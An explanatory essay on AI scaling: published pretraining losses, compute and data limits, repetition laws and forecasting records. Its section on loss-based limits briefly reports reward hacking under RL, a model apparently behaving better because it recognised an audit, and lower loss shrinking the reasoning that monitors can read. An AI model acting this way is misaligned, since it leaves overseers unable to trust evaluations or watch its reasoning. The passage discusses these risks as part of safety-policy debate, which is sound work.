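RL on language models needs pretraining for practical reasons. Programs have learned to play Go through RL alone, starting from random moves. A Go game between two random players produces a winner, so there is something to reward from the first game. Random text almost never contains a valid proof, so RL on language needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, or problems easy enough to start from. Pretraining supplies a model that sometimes succeeds, and a better base model succeeds often enough to learn from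 harder problems.

For forecasting, it matters little whether RL creates an ability or makes a rare one reliable. Either way, a model's usable abilities can grow a great deal while its pretraining loss stays the same. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed about half of the recent progress in open-weight reasoning models.

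## Pretraining loss at the leading companies, 2022 to 2026

The leading companies long kept their pretraining losses secret, so outsiders had to judge pretraining by the finished models. In 2024 and 2025, many concluded that scaling up pretraining no longer produced worthwhile gains. Outsiders can now check that conclusion against the loss records that OpenAI published in November 2026 and Anthropic published in December.

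### The plateau debate

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. The following month, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but the supply of internet text, which he compared to a fossil fuel, does not. He was predicting that premise 4 would fail. He did not dispute premise 1, that loss falls predictably while the inputs grow.

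OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it the company's largest model yet. Developers paid 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But it solved only 36.7% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, while o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason with RL, solved 87.3%. Many commentators concluded that progress from scaling up pretraining had stalled. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API that July.

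The comparison with o3-mini was a poor test of pretraining, because GPT-4.5 had no training in long reasoning. GPT-4o, which also lacked that training, solved 9.3% of the same problems, and GPT-4.5 solved about four times as many. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had focused on making its models cheaper to run, and outsiders had seen few attempts at much larger pretraining runs.

### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published losses for 13 base models, all measured on the same held-out part of OpenAI's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' records, gives more exact ones for several later models:

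| Model | Year | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, though it came out almost three years later, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. People who thought OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were therefore largely right about the models they could see, but wrong to think it could go no further. Raschka reads the record as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing.

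GPT-4.5's loss was only 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, a surprisingly small improvement. When it came out, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that it used roughly ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. If the improvement was a third of GPT-4's reducible loss, the irreducible loss would be about 0.81, but GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already well below that. So either GPT-4.5 used less compute than Karpathy thought, its training went worse than a scaling law would predict, or loss on this code falls more slowly with compute than loss on the Chinchilla data.

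Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. The connection with mathematics was made only after the results were known. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, noted in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 does specify a loss in advance, but "transformative" could describe many things. The forecast would test the strong form of the scaling hypothesis much better if it also specified the tasks.

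Pachocki also reports that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Loss therefore measures how well a model predicts without reasoning first, but writing a long proof also depends on how well the model uses thousands of tokens of reasoning. Models learn that skill largely through RL, so a base model with a loss of 0.76 might not have produced the mathematical results by itself.

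### Faster progress in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since widened the estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

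The range is wide because there are few models and the researchers used the same data to locate the break. The slow line also averages very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed for most of the next three years, except with GPT-4.5.

Scaling laws suggest that the loss should fall more slowly over time. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction each year, and so by a smaller amount. For example, if the reducible loss starts at 0.40 and falls by a quarter each year, the yearly reductions are 0.10, 0.075 and 0.056. For steady growth in compute to make the loss fall seven times faster, the logarithm of the yearly growth factor would have to rise at least sevenfold. A company whose training compute had been growing fourfold a year would need it to grow by a factor of at least 4⁷, or about 16,000,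 every year, which no company can sustain. A faster fall could still come from a single large jump in compute after a long pause, or from a change in methods.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and methods in a measure called effective compute, which is the amount of compute an older method would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = actual compute × efficiency gain

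If the old method needs 5 × 10²⁵ operations to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁵, the efficiency gain is 5. A run of 10²⁵ operations with the new method then has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵. Putting that number into a scaling law fitted to the old method gives the new model's loss.

Working backwards from OpenAI's losses is difficult, because the answer depends heavily on the irreducible loss of its code, which nobody outside the company knows. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would require the following increases:

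| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 12 times |
| 0.7 | about 900 times |

The exponent for OpenAI's code may differ too. The fall could therefore represent a fairly ordinary improvement or an enormous one.

Patel and Han measured efficiency gains directly, though only in small models. They trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and compared benchmark scores. Better data had the same effect as 12.0 times the compute, and better model design and training settings had the same effect as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so their combined effect was equivalent to about 44 times the compute, or nearly a doubling every year.

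These figures may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. They also argue that better designs have mainly made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. That benefit can't be measured as an efficiency gain, because the older method might never have completed the larger run.

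The gain from a method also varies with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a sparse design is equivalent to 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times in a run of 10²⁵. An estimate of effective compute therefore has to specify both the older method and the scale of the comparison.

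A chart of loss against dates cannot confirm a scaling law, because a scaling law holds only for a fixed training recipe, and a company may change its recipe as well as its compute between two dates. If one company used ten times as much compute with the same recipe, and another improved its recipe without using more compute, their charts could look identical. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. That chart would help, but it would be a strict test only for models trained with the same recipe.

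Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. That limit is only 2.6 times the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model from 2024. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in ability, and that a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than its training compute is. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

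The scaling hypothesis says that enlarging models, data and compute is enough. If Kaplan is right, much of the recent improvement came from learning to train models better, so falling loss is weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's post gives Anthropic's losses since 2023. It also gives scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. 机器之心 lists these values, among others:

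| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not listed |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
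| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic test on different text and use different units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore does not mean that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761. Units alone can make a large difference, since a loss of 0.761 per token equals 0.217 per byte if tokens average 3.5 bytes. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 16% since mid-2024 and Anthropic's by 15%, but those falls could be very different shares of the reducible loss.

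Anthropic's progress also seems to have sped up in 2026, though METR finds this less clear than at OpenAI. The result depends on which models one counts. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, the loss fell at 0.025 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by another 0.013 in about half a year, roughly the same rate. Using the unreleased model from November as the endpoint instead gives a rate of 0.043 a year. But that comparison exaggerates the change, because companies usually have a model for some time before they release it. In August, before Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic already had an unreleased model with nearly the same loss.

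### Possible causes of the break

Some proposed explanations concern how the loss was measured. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o onwards. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for the change. Splitting the same text into fewer tokens raises the loss per token, so if the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 in GPT-4's units, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. The tokenizer could therefore explain part of the flat period, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

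The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. A small test set gives a noisy estimate of a model's loss on code in general, but every model was tested on the same code, so much of that noise affects all of them alike and is unlikely to produce a series of falls in the right order. Leaked test code would be a more serious problem, because copies of a few held-out files in the later models' training data could noticeably lower those models' average loss.

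More code in the training data could also lower this loss without making the models much better at anything else. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to train its models on more code, and Raschka mentions that companies are still working out what share of the data should be code. This is probably part of the explanation, but the published figures can't show how large a part. Measuring the same 13 models' losses on ordinary prose would help to answer that.

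Among the explanations that involve real progress, a backlog of improvements fits OpenAI's record best. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied all the accumulated improvements, and then used the extra computing power it had acquired in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another large run, which outsiders estimate takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

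This account explains why the loss was flat for so long before it fell, and why the trend changed more sharply at OpenAI than at Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling. It also combines two other explanations, more compute and better methods. OpenAI could have made both kinds of improvement at an ordinary pace and still produced a sudden fall by putting them into its models all at once.

AI agents that write code and run experiments might also have found better training methods, and companies were using them much more by 2026. But Pachocki writes that AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", which suggests that it had not yet begun. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist questions a similar explanation for faster progress on the ECI. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when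 coding agents were still weak, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

That argument is a good reason not to credit AI agents with every acceleration, but it can't explain the break in pretraining loss, because RL comes after pretraining. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas growing help from AI should keep the loss falling fast. The unreleased model's loss of 0.732 shows that the fall had not stopped by November 2026, but a large backlog could take several models to use up. OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 about two and a half months after that model at METR's faster rate, or about a year and a half after it at the earlier rate.

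### Why the capability indices show no matching break

If lower loss brings greater ability, a sudden fall in loss should produce a sudden rise in ability. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, the METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich propose that scores depend on both the base model's loss and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens. Both indices allow long chains of reasoning, so better use of them raises the scores even when the loss stays the same.

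In a note that had less review than its reports, METR suggests that OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more through pretraining in 2026. The indices could then rise steadily while the source of the progress changed. This explanation fits the gains from RL at nearly constant loss, such as those between GPT-4o and o3. But a steady rise would also be expected if much of the fall in loss was specific to code, or if lower loss now brings less ability than before.

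Anthropic's pretraining loss and AECI scores were less closely connected than premise 2 might suggest. Its three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI rose from 130 to 140.5. In 2026, lower loss and higher scores mostly went together, but the unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower AECI. Differences in post-training may be enough to explain that.

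### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a safety proposal. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not develop models beyond each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to 机器之心, Pachocki gives four reasons for using loss:

- It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number.
- It does not saturate as quickly as benchmarks do.
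- It can give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for.
- Developers can measure it before RL, a stage that may carry risks of its own.

A limit based on loss would also account for better training methods, unlike the compute thresholds in existing laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, but more efficient training could eventually bring frontier models below that too.

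Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and that companies should share it, but has three objections to using it as a limit.

The main limitation of pretraining loss as a measure of ability is that it misses what RL adds. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's code, they could not have built GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, AECI 137), but they could have built the more capable o3 (loss 0.902, AECI 149). Kaplan therefore treats a low loss as good evidence that a model is capable, but does not take a high loss as a guarantee that it is weak.

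Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. For example, a company could postpone the final learning-rate drop, which lowers the loss, until after the official measurement. It could also add other objectives to training, or use a format that doesn't match the test text. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, and the finished model could be just as good. Lowering a model's score on a capability index is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. A detailed measurement procedure could prevent some of these tricks, such as postponing the learning-rate drop, but not a switch to training methods that don't predict the next token.

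The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more RL, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the rewards of one can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend. Kaplan supports this objection with automated audits of four models post-trained in the same period. The rating for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

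Four models are not much evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising when it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too, and considers unlimited RL the greater danger.

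Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test the unreleased models, and both companies have committed to this arrangement. Developers can measure a capability index only after they have built the model. Kaplan therefore links these measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research.

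The disagreement is mainly about premises 2 and 3. A loss limit can restrain dangerous abilities only if lower loss brings greater ability in a fairly stable way and most of that ability is already in the base model. Kaplan's lower bound assumes much of premise 2, but the o3 example directly challenges premise 3. Premise 1 would help a company predict whether a planned run will cross the limit, but it matters less because the company can also measure the loss during training and stop. Premise 4 matters only because a limit would be pointless if loss were about to stop falling anyway.

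## Whether data and compute can keep growing

Premise 4, that data and compute can keep growing, depends on factories, power stations and money as well as on how neural networks learn. No input can grow severalfold every year forever, so the premise can only hold for a limited time. The important questions for the scaling hypothesis are how long it will hold and how much is lost when growth slows.

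### Growth in training compute

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Companies ran more chips at once, bought better chips and trained for longer. Chips became cheaper for the same performance, so the cost of training rose more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year.

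The latest records fall well below that trend. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was the largest known training run at the time, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The largest is now GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶, according to Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's estimates. Compute therefore grew by a factor of 1.9 in 14 months, compared with the factor of 6.5 that fivefold yearly growth would have produced.

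This comparison is uncertain because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so a larger run may be missing. The estimates also cover all of training, and RL may account for a good part of both totals. OpenAI has also departed from the trend before. Each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times the compute of the one before it until GPT-5, which used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* forecast that the dip would be temporary, and GPT-6 Astra's record supports that.

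### Limits on compute

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. Chips are counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100:

| Constraint | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
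| Chips | 20 to 400 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Time for signals to pass through the network at each step | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The study concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, limited first by power and then by chips. That is 213 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. Companies would reach it in early 2030 if compute grew fivefold each year, or in about 2036 if it grew at the pace seen between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

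Power supply has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that the power drawn by the largest runs has grown 2.2 times a year and passed 100 megawatts, and projects 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. The record capacity of a single data center has grown at about the same rate, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Growth after 2030 looks much harder. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would take more electricity than all American homes and businesses now buy.

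Some of the past growth in compute came from training runs becoming 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and projects that companies will reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. Larger data centers also take longer to build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but sites of more than a gigawatt usually take years, so investors have to commit to each increase before they know whether the last one paid off.

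Money may become the tightest limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the chips for a leading 2030 model would cost about $200 billion. But companies are still increasing their spending quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the facilities behind it, and its yearly spending is growing fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

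A few companies can increase their compute this fast partly because they are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that their compute can grow only as fast as the world total.

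To quadruple the world's total AI compute every year, spending would have to multiply by 2.7 each year, because AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. Progress would continue after a slowdown, because companies would still add chips every year. But the rapid growth in compute since 2020 probably can't last far beyond 2030, and it could slow sooner.

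### The stock of public text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the best-known estimate of how much text is available. In 2022, they predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They changed the forecast after learning that carefully filtered web pages could replace books and other curated text, and that models could usefully train on the same text several times. The 300 trillion figure already accounts for this repetition.

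When a developer reaches that limit depends heavily on how it divides its compute between model size and training tokens. With Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a training run would use all 300 trillion tokens at about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 29 times GPT-6 Astra's compute. With the 680 tokens per parameter of the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, it would use them all at only 8 × 10²⁶ operations, less than GPT-6 Astra's compute. Developers who want small models that are cheap to run will therefore face the shortage first.

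Developers who run short of data can make the model larger. A compute-optimal run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 820 trillion tokens. If a developer had only 300 trillion and put the remaining compute into a model 2.7 times as large, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that the reducible loss would be only 4% higher. The exact figure is unreliable because the largest run used to fit the formula had tens of millions of times less compute. The general conclusion that a moderate departure from the best split between model size and data raises the loss only slightly is more reliable.

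### What repetition adds

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models in 2023, with up to 9 billion parameters, to measure the value of repeated text. Their law replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number of effective tokens:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" (2023) estimates that training on repeated text is worth as much as training on U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)) tokens of new text. U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15.4. The first repeat is worth almost as much as new text, and each further repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. However many times the text is repeated, it can't be worth more than 16.4 × U tokens of new text.

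In Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, R* is not a constant. The team trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters and found that repetition loses its value sooner when the model is larger or has more distinct tokens per parameter:

R* = K × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

N is the number of parameters, and the natural logarithm of K is 10.93. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion distinct tokens, or 20 per parameter, R* is about 4. The two laws then give these numbers of effective tokens:

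| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens, 2023 law | Effective tokens, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| 4 | 48 billion | 45 billion | 37 billion |
| 40 | 480 billion | 182 billion | 60 billion |

Under both laws, four passes over the data are worth the extra compute. The laws give different results for 40 passes, which take ten times as much compute as four. With the loss coefficients Qin and colleagues fitted, the first three repeats lower the loss by about 0.27 and the next 36 by only 0.08. Forty passes over this dataset is longer than any run they trained, so the 40-pass row is an extrapolation even for a model of this size.

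Their law predicts even less benefit from repetition for large models. For 7 billion parameters at the same ratio, R* would be about 1.5, and 40 passes would be worth only 2.5 times the original text. If so, the 300 trillion token figure allows too much for repetition in the largest models. But 7 billion parameters is more than ten times the largest model in the fit, and the exponents have wide margins of error. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of about that size, so their law deserves more weight there.

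Neither law allows repetition to do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token at full value and then add a penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

P is a constant that measures how strongly the model overfits. In this simplest version, the penalty for 40 passes is 13 times the penalty for four. In a more detailed version that fits better, each additional repeat adds more to the penalty than the last. Past a certain amount of compute, a developer should therefore train a larger model for fewer passes.

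Lovelace and colleagues tested this advice by training the model that each law recommended. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the results were:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

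Their law also gave the best result at the two other budgets they tried. They found that using ten times the standard weight decay, which keeps parameters small, reduced the penalty from repetition by about 70%, so the harm depends partly on the training method.

The penalty grows with the number of parameters per distinct token. The winning model in the table had more than four parameters per token, while a compute-optimal model has one for every 20 tokens. Overfitting is therefore a bigger problem in fields where text is scarce, such as specialised mathematics or languages with few speakers, than in general pretraining.

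### Synthetic data

Companies can also train on text that models write. Qin and colleagues tested the simplest kind, paraphrases, by having a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or a list of questions and answers. According to their scaling law, at 20 training tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrasing is worth at most about 18 extra copies of the original text to a 50-million-parameter model, but only 0.7 of a copy to a 600-million-parameter model. Plain repetition helped the larger model more than paraphrasing did.

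Qin and colleagues also cite results that look far better. One team reached the same performance about three times faster by training on rephrased web pages, and another reported a speed-up of five to ten times when rephrased text made up about 30% of the training data. These results don't necessarily conflict with the low ceiling, because a method can speed up early learning while adding little beyond what a model could eventually learn from the original text. The ceiling might also be higher if the text were generated by a more capable model than the small one used here.

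A paraphrase can contain only what was in the original document and what the model writing it had already learned. If that model is stronger than the one being trained, the synthetic text passes on some of its knowledge, but this does little for a company whose best model is the one writing the paraphrases. Training on synthetic text can also make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model was trained on the previous generation's output, rare material disappeared first and then quality collapsed. Keeping human text in the training data prevents most of this.

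Model-written text is more promising as training data when something other than the model can check it. If a model writes a thousand solutions to a problem and a program keeps the ten that pass its tests, the selection adds information that neither the model nor any document supplied. *AI in 2030* predicts that this kind of data will let training compute keep growing even if the supply of human text grows slowly. This method effectively turns compute into data, but it works best in mathematics and programming. A model trained this way also learns from its own successful attempts, as in reinforcement learning, so its gains are weaker evidence for the original idea that predicting human text is enough.

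### How to forecast from scaling

A full forecast based on scaling has four steps, and the error grows at each one. For example, someone might try to forecast OpenAI's best model two years after GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss on the company's code was 0.761.

1. **Project compute.** Fivefold yearly growth gives 25 times as much compute. The recent pace of about 1.7 times a year gives 3 times.
2. **Add gains in method.** Patel and Han's estimate for small models, nearly a doubling each year, multiplies effective compute by another 3.5. The range is now 10 to 88 times. Nobody knows whether the estimate holds for the largest models, and a breakthrough would make it far too low.
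3. **Predict loss.** With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, effective compute 88 times larger removes 55% of the reducible loss, and 10 times larger removes 34%. The forecast also depends on the irreducible loss of the test text, which outsiders have to guess.
4. **Infer ability.** The forecaster has to translate the loss into tasks that the model will be able to do.

After three steps, the forecast looks like this:

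| Growth in compute | Loss if the irreducible loss is 0.5 | Loss if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1.7 times a year | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Pachocki expects transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Half of these forecasts fall below that range and half above it, so even if he is right, it is unclear whether those abilities will arrive by 2028. OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, so the two forecasts on the right are probably too pessimistic.

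The fourth step is the weakest because the first three deal with measurable quantities that change smoothly. No formula converts loss on general text into success on a particular task, and RL can add a great deal of ability while the loss stays the same. And if every current model fails a task, there are no scores to extrapolate.

Many forecasters avoid the middle steps by directly extending a trend in benchmark scores. *AI in 2030* projects compute to check that the trend can continue, then extrapolates scores only on benchmarks where models have begun to improve. It treats the result as a minimum and says this method can't predict when AI will match skilled people at every mental task.

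The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a test of the simpler method. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of the leading reasoning models up to June 2026 and extended it to mid-November, which gave a forecast of 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The forecast was reasonable but low, even though it looked only five months ahead. It also did not predict which new tasks the model would be able to do.

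### How forecasts have fared

Most forecasters have expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with results, including Todd's own:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
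| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

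Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. AI researchers did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

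Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since late 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread the shape of benchmark curves. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be close to rapid improvement. This second mistake was in the fourth step of a scaling forecast.

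Mathematics is the clearest example of progress that extrapolation can miss. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* named proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which AI had improved little with scale. A year later, as Todd recounts, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2027.

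These misses are strong evidence that progress was not about to stall, but weaker evidence for the scaling hypothesis. The forecasts were mostly about finished models, and Todd's original case for rapid progress relied on four sources of improvement: pretraining, RL, more compute for each answer, and better software for running agents. The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where RL works best. The known record for training compute also less than doubled during the period in which the forecasts fell short. A forecaster who relied on pretraining compute alone would probably have underestimated the results even more, so the misses suggest that scaling pretraining was only part of what drove progress.

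### Experts who doubt that scaling is enough

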